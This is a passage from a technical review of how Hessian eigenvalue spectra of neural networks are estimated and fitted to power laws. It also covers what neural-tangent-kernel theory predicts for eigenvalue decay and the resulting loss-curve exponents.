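| 1,200 | λ_1/1,440,000 | 1.4 million |

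With 150 million modes, the algorithm would need about 12,000 steps to reach the last eigenvalue of the spectrum in the right-hand column. Large negative eigenvalues reduce how far it gets in a given number of steps, because it has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before the small eigenvalues in between. Meterez and colleagues say this is why their estimates were less certain for the full Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

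Meterez and colleagues also use Gauss-Radau quadrature to bound the number of eigenvalues above any threshold λ. This method adds a row and a column to T so that λ becomes one of its eigenvalues. The total weight above λ is then a lower bound on the true weight, and adding the weight at λ gives an upper bound. These bounds don't account for the randomness of the starting vector. In the tail, that randomness matters little because each Ritz value represents many eigenvalues, whose random weights average out. In the head, the weight of a single eigenvalue can be several times larger or smaller than 1/p. As a further check, they ran the procedure on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, and it recovered them closely even deep in the tail.

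### Models with 70 and 120 billion parameters

Training software usually splits a large model's parameters among GPUs in a way that destroys the record needed for a second differentiation. Granziol's software, HessFormer, places whole layers on different GPUs instead. This preserves the record but leaves most GPUs idle at any moment. Granziol used it to run ten Lanczos steps on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, on one machine with eight GPUs.

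Granziol and Juarev avoid the second differentiation by using finite differences. Each GPU shifts its own share of the parameters by εv in either direction, which leaves only two ordinary gradient computations. On a model with 32 billion parameters, a Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for HessFormer. Their largest measurement is a ten-step spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, on 64-token sequences of Wikipedia text, with ε = 10^(−4) and no reorthogonalisation. The spectrum contains very large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

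The choice of text can change such a result. Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model disappeared with a larger sample of the model's own training data, but not with a larger sample of Wikipedia. Granziol and Juarev saw little change on Pythia-160M when they used 30 times as much training data.

Rounding may also have affected the 120-billion-parameter result. The error formula covers rounding in the gradients but not in the shifted parameters. If a step of length 10^(−4) is spread evenly over 120 billion parameters, each moves by about 3 × 10^(−10). Single-precision numbers near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are about 2 × 10^(−9) apart, so many of the shifts would round to zero. The same calculation gives a shift of 8 × 10^(−10) for Pythia-160M at ε = 10^(−5), which could explain why that setting failed.

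Even with perfect arithmetic, ten steps could not test a power law in the tail. Granziol lists the ten Ritz values for the 70-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text. Nine range from about −82,000 to 21,000, and their weights add up to 7 × 10^(−10), which corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, 0.0145, represents the other roughly 70 billion eigenvalues, so any tail with that average would give nearly the same output.

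On news text, the corresponding value was 10^(−6). Granziol notes that this is about ten times the relative precision of the number format and leaves open whether it is zero. But rounding errors in a Lanczos step scale with the largest eigenvalue, so here they can be of order 0.01, and neither value is clearly different from zero.

### Fitting an exponent

The traditional approach is to plot the eigenvalues on log-log axes and fit a straight line by least squares. Clauset and Shalizi tried this on 10,000 random numbers drawn from a continuous power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to a histogram with equal bins gave an exponent of 1.39. Fitting one to the rank plot, the usual plot for eigenvalues, gave 2.487, which is much closer but still off by more than 40 times the fit's own standard error.

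A plot that looks straight on log-log axes is weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and Shalizi drew 100 numbers each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve), all above the same cutoff, and all three samples looked roughly straight.

They recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values x_i above a cutoff x_min, the estimate is

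δ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

with a standard error of about (δ − 1)/√n. Since α = 1/(δ − 1), the matching estimate of the capacity exponent is the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min), with a standard error of α/√n. For 1,000 independent values, that is about 3% of α.

The cutoff has to be chosen too. If it is too low, the fit includes values that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out usable data. Clauset and Shalizi choose the cutoff that minimises the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fraction of the data below any value and the fraction that the fitted law predicts. In their tests, this worked well when about 1,000 or more values were above the cutoff. Xie and colleagues instead fit a preset number of the largest eigenvalues, usually 1,000, and put the cutoff at the smallest of these.

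Statisticians call the largest values of a distribution its "tail", but in a Hessian spectrum the largest eigenvalues are called the "head". Fitting a power law above a cutoff therefore tests only the largest eigenvalues, but the late part of the loss curve depends on the small ones below the cutoff.

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law, so Clauset and Shalizi add two checks. The first compares the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data and their fitted power law with the distances for many artificial samples drawn from a true power law. They consider the power law plausible if more than 10% of the artificial samples fit worse than the data. The second compares the power law with an alternative distribution by adding up, over all the data, the logarithm of the ratio of the power law's fitted density to the alternative's. A positive total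 favours the power law if it is too large to be a chance fluctuation.

The strength of the evidence for a power law depends on which alternative distribution it is compared with. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to the eigenvalues of attention weight matrices rather than Hessians, and reports detailed results only for the comparison with an exponential distribution. An exponential is easy to rule out because it falls off much faster than a power law. A lognormal is harder to rule out because its log-log plot can stay nearly straight over a wide range.

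### Why the textbook threshold is too lenient

For n independent samples from a distribution specified in advance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the samples and the distribution exceeds 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. With n = 1,000, this threshold is 0.043. Xie and colleagues apply the threshold after fitting the exponent to the same eigenvalues. Fitting moves the predicted curve towards the data, which makes the distance smaller, so the threshold should be lower.

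Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, used simulations to calculate how much lower. For each sample size, they generated 10,000 samples from power laws with exponents between 1.5 and 4 and fitted an exponent to each sample. For samples of 1,000 values, 95% of the distances were below 0.0216, about half the textbook threshold of 0.043, and 99.9% were below 0.0358. A test using the textbook threshold would therefore reject fewer than one in a thousand true power laws, instead of the intended one in twenty.

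Their numbers apply to whole-number data, such as papers per author, and the correction is smaller for continuous data such as eigenvalues. If x follows a continuous power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution. When the mean of that distribution is fitted, the 5% threshold is about 1.09/√n, or 0.034 for 1,000 values. Some of the spectra that Xie and colleagues count as power laws have distances between 0.034 and 0.043.

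He and colleagues use a still more lenient threshold of 2/√n, or 0.063 for 1,000 values. They chose it because almost none of their simulated power-law samples exceeded it, but this does not show how many other distributions would also pass. Xie and colleagues treat a distance below the threshold as positive evidence for a power law, although it shows only that the test did not detect a difference from one.

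### Eigenvalues are not independent samples

All these thresholds assume independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a Hessian come from a single matrix and depend on one another. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b shows why. The gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

A symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b has equal eigenvalues only if a = c and b = 0. Because both conditions must hold, near-coincidences are rare when the entries are random, an effect called eigenvalue repulsion. In standard random-matrix models, the eigenvalues are therefore spaced much more evenly than independent draws, which often fall close together, and the number in a given interval fluctuates far less. The Hessian of a trained network may not follow these models closely, but it is still not safe to assume that its eigenvalues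 are independent.

Even spacing changes the meaning of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For the 1,000 eigenvalues λ_i = 1/i, the distance from the fitted power law is only about 0.002. For 1,000 independent draws from the same law, it is typically around 0.02, all due to chance. In an evenly spaced spectrum, a distance of 0.02 would indicate a systematic bend in the rank plot, but a test designed for independent samples would not distinguish that bend from noise. In deep Lanczos measurements, each Ritz value in the tail also represents thousands of eigenvalues or more, so the sample size n in the test's threshold has no obvious value. Fitting the exponent separately over different ranges of rank is a more direct check, because a bend makes the exponent change from one range to the next.

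## Do the Hessians of trained networks follow a power law?

Early studies of trained networks found that the Hessian has many eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. Since 2022, other studies have reported that the largest eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank. The detailed evidence for this power law comes mainly from about 1,000 eigenvalues of small image classifiers, which is limited evidence for conclusions about loss curves.

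### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, compared the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks before and after training. They found a bulk of eigenvalues at or near zero and a separate set of large positive outliers. The outliers depended on the data, and the bulk depended on the architecture. The networks in this paper and its follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, had only thousands of parameters. Some had two hidden layers of 30 units and classified synthetic clusters of points, while others had one hidden layer of 70 units and were trained on MNIST. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes.

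*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) found the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. On several standard datasets, the Hessians of the training and test losses each had about one outlier per class. At about the same time, *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) confirmed the bulk and outliers using 90 Lanczos steps.

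Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explains why the outliers match the classes. Each training example has one vector for each class c. This vector is the gradient that the example would produce if its label were c, multiplied by the square root of the probability that the network assigns to c. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the sum of the outer products of these vectors, divided by the number of examples. This sum doesn't subtract the vectors' mean, so a mean that many vectors share produces a large eigenvalue. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have the mean (5, 0), and their average outer product has eigenvalues 25 and 1. Subtracting the mean first would leave eigenvalues of 0 and 1.

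Each pair of a true class and a hypothetical label has its own group of vectors, so C classes give C² group means. Papyan found that, late in training, the means for one true class lie close together and far from those of other classes. The exceptions are the groups whose hypothetical label is the true one, because their vectors are close to zero. The C class averages therefore produce C dominant outliers, and the inner products between these averages predict the outliers' sizes fairly well. Early in training, the means cluster by hypothetical label instead. On ImageNet, the switch to clustering by true class came after about 10 passes through the data for VGG16 and about 18 for ResNet50.

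These studies mostly looked at histograms, which can make a power law look like a bulk with outliers. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) defines a bulk as eigenvalues whose histogram "seemingly follows a continuous distribution", and outliers as eigenvalues individually isolated from the others. For example, if the 1,000 eigenvalues λ_i = 1/i are sorted into 100 equal bins between 0 and 1, the lowest bin holds 900 of them, and empty bins separate the seven largest from one another and from the rest. On a log-log rank plot, however, all 1,000 lie on the same straight line.

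The two descriptions conflict only if there is a real gap below the outliers. Under λ_i = 1/i, the tenth eigenvalue is 10% smaller than the ninth. In a problem with ten classes, the class averages can make the drop near that rank much larger.

### The largest eigenvalues of LeNet

Xie and colleagues (2022) examined the sorted eigenvalues instead of a histogram. They trained LeNet on four image datasets, computed about 1,000 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues for each, and fitted a power law by maximum likelihood. The rank exponents α ranged from 1.01 to 1.10, which corresponds to density exponents from 1.99 to 1.91. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances were below the critical value of 0.043 for the trained networks and above it for randomly initialised ones.

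The contrast between trained and random networks is better evidence than the individual passes, because the critical value is equally too lenient for both groups. Training evidently brings the top of LeNet's spectrum closer to a power law. It is less certain that all four datasets share one exponent. For 1,000 independent values the standard error would be about 0.03, so the exponents differ by up to three standard errors. Eigenvalues are more evenly spaced than independent values, which would make the difference more significant, unless the exponent also varies this much between training runs on the same data.

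Xie and colleagues also found trained networks that failed the test. The power law disappeared in underparameterised models, which have too few parameters to fit their training examples, in networks trained on noisy labels, and in networks trained with large batches. A network trained with batches of 640 examples passed the test, but networks trained with batches of 768 or more failed.

A 20% larger batch is unlikely to change the curvature from one form to another. The test converts a continuous distance into a pass or fail, so a gradual change in the spectrum can produce an abrupt change in the result. If the distance rose from 0.042 to 0.044, the network would fail the test even though its spectrum would look almost the same. A stricter critical value would probably put the switch at a different batch size. A jump in the distance itself would be evidence of a real transition if it were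 larger than the variation between repeated runs at the same batch size.

Batch size can also affect how far training gets. If every network makes the same number of passes through the data, one trained with batches of 768 takes a sixth fewer steps than one trained with batches of 640. Since untrained networks fail the test, a network that has trained less might fail for that reason alone. Comparing networks at the same training loss would separate this effect from any direct effect of batch size.

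Even in simple models, the form of the spectrum depends on the loss and the data. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, derived the limiting spectrum for models that depend on a single weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, and simulations with 800 inputs and 6,000 examples agreed with the theory. The eigenvalues had an upper limit with the logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems, but not with the exponential loss, because its second derivatives follow a lognormal distribution. When half the inputs had a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 2, the eigenvalues formed a single bulk. Raising the 2 to 4 split the bulk in two, although the data had no class structure. A power law in a trained network therefore depends on that network, its data and its loss, and needs an explanation.

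### An earlier power law in the remainder R

Papyan had already fitted a power law in 2018, but only to the part of the Hessian that remains after subtracting the Gauss-Newton matrix, called R. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* had suggested that R should be close to zero if the loss's slopes are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the network's outputs. Papyan found that R was never negligible in VGG11 and was sometimes larger than the Gauss-Newton matrix.

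For a VGG11 network trained on part of MNIST, the spectrum of R on test images was almost symmetric about zero. Papyan fitted straight lines to the density of the absolute eigenvalues on log-log axes. One estimate of the density gave an exponent of 2.7, and another, computed from the logarithms of the eigenvalues for greater precision, gave 2.2. Each line explained 99% of the variance in its plot. The corresponding rank exponents are 0.59 and 0.83, so the second is about 40% larger than the first even though both describe the same matrix.

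Since about half of R's eigenvalues are negative, this power law can't by itself produce the loss curve of a quadratic with a minimum.

Papyan's decomposition also complicates the LeNet result. In a VGG11 network trained on MNIST, the outliers of the training Hessian came from the Gauss-Newton matrix, but the largest bulk eigenvalues came from R. On test images, the largest bulk eigenvalues came from the Gauss-Newton matrix instead. If LeNet's training Hessian resembles VGG11's, the first ten or so of the 1,000 fitted eigenvalues come mainly from the Gauss-Newton matrix and many of the others from R. A single exponent fitted to all 1,000 would then describe a mixture of the two, and the exponent for linearised training could differ. Fitting the spectrum of the Gauss-Newton matrix separately would test this.

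### Language models and the prediction of generalisation

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extend the claim from convolutional image classifiers to large language models. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, they report power-law Hessian spectra in well-trained models of both types and offer a maximum-entropy explanation. They also connect the spectra to optimisation, overparameterisation and generalisation (performance on new data).

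Granziol and Juarev conclude that the prevailing approximations to the Hessian get the spectra of large models qualitatively wrong. For language models, an approximate spectrum that fits a power law is therefore weak evidence that the spectrum of the Hessian itself follows one.

Tang and colleagues' most striking claim concerns generalisation, and it is stronger in one published version of their abstract than in another. In the conference proceedings, they write that the power-law structure of a language model "can effectively predict generalization during training". On the website of ByteDance's research group, they write that it "can often predict generalization during training in some occasions", which allows for training runs in which the spectrum predicted little. They also call older measures based on sharpness "nearly useless" for language models in the proceedings, but write on the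 website that these measures "largely fail".

Sharpness usually means the largest Hessian eigenvalue. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) describes it as the most commonly studied measure of curvature. Its link to generalisation is indirect, because two networks can compute the same function with different curvatures. For example, a network with parameters a and b and output abx gives the output x at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At x = 1 with squared loss, the nonzero Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

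A rank exponent is more robust in one respect, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant leaves it unchanged. But rescaling some layers of a large network relative to others can change different eigenvalues by different factors, so networks that compute the same function can have different exponents.

A prediction made during a single training run is also easy to overrate. The loss on new data usually falls for most of the run, so any measure that changes steadily with training will correlate with it. A harder test would be whether, among runs that have reached the same training loss, the spectra predict which model performs better on new data. Even if they did, the spectrum might not determine the shape of the loss curve, because the same feature of the data could affect both.

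### A power law in the gradients

The gradient changes from one mini-batch to the next, and the covariance matrix of these gradients describes how much they vary in each direction. Researchers often assume that, near a minimum, this matrix is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, compared the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices in LeNet and in a fully connected network. The covariance spectrum passed their power-law test with these rank exponents:

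| Network and data | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.302 | 1.428 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.257 | 1.300 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.866 | 0.864 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances were about 0.02 for LeNet, well below the critical value of 0.043. For the fully connected network they were about 0.042, which narrowly passes but would fail at the threshold of 0.034 that accounts for the exponent being fitted.

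In trained networks, the covariance and the Hessian both had nearly straight rank plots with similar slopes, but matching eigenvalues sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) offers a more precise relation. The two matrices have approximately the same eigenvectors, and their diagonal entries are related by

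C_ii ∝ H_ii^γ, with γ between 1 and 2

If the same relation holds for the eigenvalues, the covariance's rank exponent should be γ times the Hessian's. For LeNet trained on MNIST, the fitted exponents are 1.302 for the covariance and 1.009 for the Hessian. Their ratio, 1.29, is within the predicted range for γ.

The gradient covariance follows a power law in many networks whose Hessians do not. It followed one before training, after training on labels that were 40% noisy, 80% noisy or completely random, and on Avila, a non-image dataset with ten input features. A power law in the gradients is therefore poor evidence for one in the Hessian.

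Xie and colleagues found that fully connected networks needed a width of about 70 units to show a power law, while depth made little difference. For purely linear networks, they report a power law in their discussion but none in a figure caption. The power law persisted with momentum, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters) and gradient clipping (which limits the length of each gradient), but not with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. These results may not carry over to language models, because developers train most of them with Adam or a closely related optimiser and the study included no large transformers.

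The covariance spectra also show that class outliers and a power law can occur together. Data with C classes usually gave C − 1 outliers, or nine for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the ninth eigenvalue could be ten times larger than the tenth. Giving LeNet 100 outputs instead of 10 on CIFAR-10 did not change the number of outliers, which suggests that this number depends on the classes in the data. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made the gap between the outliers and the other eigenvalues much smaller. The remaining eigenvalues still lay close to a straight line.

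Gradient noise can have a power-law covariance without having power-law tails. For an untrained LeNet on CIFAR-10, the sizes of the 62,006 components of a single gradient passed the power-law test in 82% of cases. But when Xie and colleagues followed one parameter's gradient over many batches, the values never passed the test, and for 67% of the parameters they were consistent with a bell curve. Both results are possible because the noise can have a bell-shaped distribution in every direction while its variance differs greatly between directions.

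A power law also affects how stable the eigenvectors are. If λ_i = 1/i, the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues is 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 0.5 for i = 1 but only about a millionth for i = 1000. A standard theorem bounds how far a small change to a matrix can rotate an eigenvector, and the bound is proportional to the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. A small change can therefore leave the leading eigenvectors nearly fixed while rotating those further down substantially. Rotation among neighbouring modes has little effect on the loss curve, because modes with nearly equal eigenvalues decay at nearly the same rate.

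### How much of the loss curve could these eigenvalues explain?

The Hessian of a LeNet with 62,006 parameters has 62,006 eigenvalues, so the 1,000 largest are 1.6% of the spectrum. With rank exponents of 1.01 to 1.10, the first eigenvalue is about 1,100 to 2,000 times the thousandth. On a quadratic with this spectrum and a step size of 1/λ_1, gradient descent takes about 1,100 to 2,000 steps to substantially reduce the error along the thousandth eigenvector. After that, the loss depends almost entirely on the smaller eigenvalues, which the power-law fit does not cover.

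The effect can be large. Suppose that two problems both have λ_i = 1/i for the first 1,000 modes and a starting excess loss of i^(−1.5) in every mode. In problem A, the eigenvalues continue as 1/i without end. In problem B, they fall as 1,000/i² after the thousandth. A fit to the top 1,000 gives α = 1 for both problems, but their losses soon diverge:

| Steps | Excess loss, problem A | Excess loss, problem B |
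|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 10⁴ | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| 10⁵ | 0.0040 | 0.015 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.0086 |

The late loss exponent is ½ in problem A and ¼ in problem B. After a million steps, the loss in B is nearly seven times as high as in A. Only measurements further into the tail, such as those by Meterez and colleagues on a language model, can distinguish cases like these.

Even within the fitted range, these fits give only α, but the loss exponent also depends on the source exponent β.

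The gradient's direction also doesn't show where most of the excess loss lies. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer observed in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) that gradients during training lie mostly in the space spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors, about one per class. But the squared gradient in mode i equals 2λ_i E_i, where E_i is the excess loss in that mode, so modes with large eigenvalues make up a larger share of the squared gradient than of the excess loss. If λ_i and E_i are both proportional to 1/i and there are a million modes, the top ten account for 94% of the squared gradient but only 20% of the excess loss.

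## What does theory predict for the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network has an explicit formula, so we can calculate the exponents α and β without measuring them. The small eigenvalues depend mainly on how smooth the formula is where its two inputs coincide. For networks of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), this gives α = 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the inputs. The predictions match experiments when d is small, but are of little use for images if d is the number of pixels.

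The theory replaces the n training examples with the whole data distribution. The kernel matrix then becomes an operator that acts on functions:

(Ag)(x) = ∫ Θ(x, x′) μ(x′) g(x′) dx′

Here μ is the density of the inputs and g is the network's current error at each input. The eigenvalues of A play the same role as before, and each mode is now a function of the input.

### Kernel smoothness and eigenvalue decay

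If the inputs are spread evenly around a large circle and the kernel depends only on the distance z between two inputs, the modes are sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalue of each wave is the strength of its frequency in the kernel. The kernel exp(−|z|) has a sharp peak at z = 0, and its strength at frequency k is proportional to 1/(1 + k²). The kernel exp(−z²/2) has a rounded peak, and its strength is proportional to exp(−k²/2). At k = 10, the strength relative to k = 0 is about 10^(−2) for the sharp peak and 10^(−22) for the rounded one. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) describes the general pattern that rough kernels have more strength at high frequencies, so their eigenvalues fall more slowly.

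In d dimensions, suppose that the kernel near x = x′ is a smooth function plus a term proportional to |x − x′|^a. The number a is the degree of the singularity. It can't be an even whole number, because |x − x′|² is a polynomial in the coordinates and therefore smooth. The Fourier transform of |x − x′|^a falls as k^(−(d+a)), and the number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d. A wave of frequency k therefore has a rank i proportional to k^d, and its eigenvalue is

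λ_i ∝ k^(−(d+a)) ∝ i^(−(d+a)/d), so α = 1 + a/d

Real inputs are not spread evenly, so Velikanov and Yarotsky rely on a theorem that Birman and Solomjak proved in 1970. The idea is to cut the input space into many small cells. For two inputs in different cells the kernel is smooth, so these pairs hardly affect the small eigenvalues. Within one cell, the density is nearly constant and the singular part of the kernel depends almost entirely on x − x′, so the Fourier argument applies. Adding up the cells gives the number of eigenvalues above λ:

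N(λ) ≈ λ^(−d/(d+a)) ∫ γ(x) μ(x)^(d/(d+a)) dx

The factor γ(x) depends on the shape of the singularity at x. The density μ appears only in the integral, so it changes the constant but not the exponent.

### The kink in a ReLU network's kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer and random starting weights and biases of typical size σ_w and σ_b. Extend each input x to the vector (σ_w x, σ_b). If two extended inputs have lengths r and r′ and the angle between them is φ, the kernel of the infinitely wide network is

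Θ = (σ_w²/2π)·r r′·[sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ]

The kink comes from hidden units switching on and off. A unit contributes to the gradient only where it is active, and (π − φ)/2π is the fraction of units active at both inputs. As x′ moves away from x in any direction, this fraction falls in proportion to the distance, so the kernel has a cone-shaped peak at x′ = x.

For small angles, the bracket is

2π − φ − πφ² + (5/6)φ³ + …

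The angle φ is proportional to the distance |x − x′| when the inputs are close. Even powers of φ are smooth and odd powers are not, so the leading singular term is −φ, with degree a = 1. This gives

α = 1 + 1/d

The argument requires biases (σ_b > 0). Without them, two different inputs on the same ray from the origin would have φ = 0, so the kernel would be singular at some pairs of distinct inputs as well as at coinciding ones. The first preprint misprints the exponent as 1/d in one place, but the published version has the correct formula.

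Adding hidden layers changes the constant but not the exponent, because the kernel of a deeper ReLU network is still singular with degree 1. A smoother activation makes the eigenvalues fall faster. For units that output max(z, 0)^q, the degree is 2q − 1 and α = 1 + (2q − 1)/d, except when q is a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. In four dimensions, squaring the ReLU raises α from 1.25 to 1.75.

### Two loss exponents

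The loss exponent ξ = (β − 1)/α also depends on the starting error. Velikanov and Yarotsky work out two cases.

In the first, the starting error jumps across a sharp boundary, as it does when the target is 1 inside some region and 0 outside. By time t, gradient descent has learned the waves with eigenvalues above about 1/t. Since λ ∝ k^(−(d+1)), these are the waves with frequencies up to

k ∝ t^(1/(d+1))

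The network can now reproduce details larger than about 1/k. The remaining error is mostly in a layer of that thickness around the boundary, so the loss is proportional to 1/k:

L(t) ∝ t^(−1/(d+1))

In terms of rank, the excess loss beyond mode i falls as i^(−1/d), so β = 1 + 1/d, the same as α.

In the second case, the starting error is itself the output of a wide network with random weights. Such a function is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution. The covariance between its values at two inputs is proportional to

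sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ = π − (π/2)φ² + (1/3)φ³ + …

The terms in φ cancel, so the singularity has degree 3. The average squared strength of a wave then falls as k^(−(d+3)), and the total over all frequencies above k falls as k^(−3). Substituting the same k as before gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−3/(d+1))

Here β = 1 + 3/d. The error is smoother than in the first case, so less of it is in the slow modes. The table shows how much longer training must run to reduce the loss tenfold.

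| d | α | ξ, sharp boundary | Time factor | ξ, random network | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 100 | 3/2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1/5 | 100,000 | 3/5 | 46 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1/11 | 10^11 | 3/11 | 4,600 |

For a sharp boundary in four dimensions, a network that reached a given loss after 1,000 steps would need 100 million steps to reach a tenth of that loss.

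Velikanov and Yarotsky also derive the constants. In the first case, the constant is the sum of contributions from every part of the boundary, each proportional to the square of the jump there. To calculate it, they cover the input space with smooth, overlapping windows, because the edges of separate cells would distort how the error divides among the modes.

The second case matters in practice because the starting error is the difference between the network's initial output and the target, and under ordinary initialisation that output is a random function of this kind. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that its smoothness relative to the kernel is exactly 3/(d+1). They define smoothness through the classical source condition, and for power laws the limiting exponent in that condition equals ξ. So even a perfectly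 smooth target can't give a loss exponent above 3/(d+1) unless the initial output is removed.

One way to make a network's output start at zero is mirrored initialisation, which subtracts one copy of the network from an identical copy. Chen and colleagues compared training with and without it on artificial data with 5 and 10 dimensions and a smooth target. As the number of training examples grew, the error on new data fell faster with mirrored initialisation.

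### Experiments in low dimensions

Velikanov and Yarotsky tested the formulas on inputs from a mixture of eight Gaussian clouds with random centres, in two and four dimensions. They chose an asymmetric distribution because highly symmetric ones can be solved exactly and would not test the general argument. They measured α and β by computing the kernel of an infinitely wide network on 10,000 points and finding all its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. They measured the loss by training a network with 3,000 hidden units on 10,000 points, with a step size close to the limit 2/λ_1. One target was the output of a random network with a million hidden units, and the other was 1 inside a ball and 0 outside.

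The eigenvalues, the starting error beyond each rank and the loss curves all approached the predicted power laws. This is a stronger test than comparing slopes, because the theory also predicts the height of each line and leaves nothing to fit. But the paper shows the agreement only in plots, without fitted exponents for these runs. The slope is hardest to check for the ball in four dimensions, where ξ = 1/5 and the loss falls only tenfold between t = 1 and t = 100,000, about where the plotted curves end.

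Another experiment used three-dimensional inputs and networks with one, two or three hidden layers. The slopes agreed with α = 4/3 and ξ = 3/4 at every depth, but the heights of the curves differed.

### More general input distributions

Other early proofs of the same eigenvalue exponent assumed inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, extend it to ReLU networks with several hidden layers and to almost any input density. The density needs to be fairly regular and to fall off fast enough far from the origin, at least as fast as (1 + |x|²)^(−(d+3)/2). The proof has four main steps:

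1. Append a 1 to each input and rescale the result to length 1. This maps the whole d-dimensional input space onto half of a sphere.
2. On the sphere, the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, apart from a factor for each input's length and an added constant. The length factors have the same effect as changing the density.
3. For inputs spread uniformly over the whole sphere, earlier work had already shown that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d).
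4. Restricting the inputs to part of the sphere, or weighting them unevenly, does not change this rate. This is the main new result. The added constant doesn't change the rate either.

The result is weaker than Velikanov and Yarotsky's in one respect, because it bounds each eigenvalue between two constant multiples of i^(−(d+1)/d) without showing that the ratio of the eigenvalue to this power converges as i grows. If the ratio kept fluctuating, the loss exponents would stay the same, but the exact formula for the loss would no longer hold.

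Formulas for this exponent can look different because papers count dimensions differently. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives (p + 1)/p for inputs with p dimensions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives d/(d − 1) for inputs on the unit sphere in d-dimensional space. That sphere has d − 1 dimensions, and substituting p = d − 1 into the first formula gives the second.

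These loss predictions all assume squared loss and a fixed kernel, but the kernels of ordinary networks change during training. With cross-entropy, the eigenvalues also depend on H_f, which changes with the network's predictions. The proofs require inputs that fill a d-dimensional region, because the kink affects the spectrum through pairs of inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it does not obviously fill such a region, and the formula does not directly give an exponent for a language model.

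### Why the number of pixels is a poor guide

Setting d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, gives α = 1.0013 and, for a sharp boundary, a loss exponent of ξ = 1/785. Reducing the loss tenfold would then multiply the training time by 10^785. The measured loss exponent on MNIST is about 0.25.

One reason for the mismatch is that the power law starts at higher ranks when d is larger. Velikanov and Yarotsky saw this when they computed spectra for 1, 3, 6 and 10 dimensions with up to 10,000 points. The sphere shows why. When inputs cover it uniformly, the modes come in groups of increasing frequency, and all modes in a group share one eigenvalue. In a formula that Li and colleagues use, group n contains

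C(n+d, n) − C(n+d−2, n−2)

modes, where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m, and the second term is zero for n below 2.

| Group | Modes, d = 2 | Modes, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 785 |
| 2 | 5 | 308,504 |
| 3 | 7 | about 81 million |

For d = 2, the first 100 modes cover ten groups, enough to show a trend. For d = 784, the 60,000 training images of MNIST would give only 60,000 eigenvalues, too few to complete group 2. A plot of these eigenvalues by rank would show three steps, and the exponent 1.0013 would apply only at ranks far beyond the size of the dataset.

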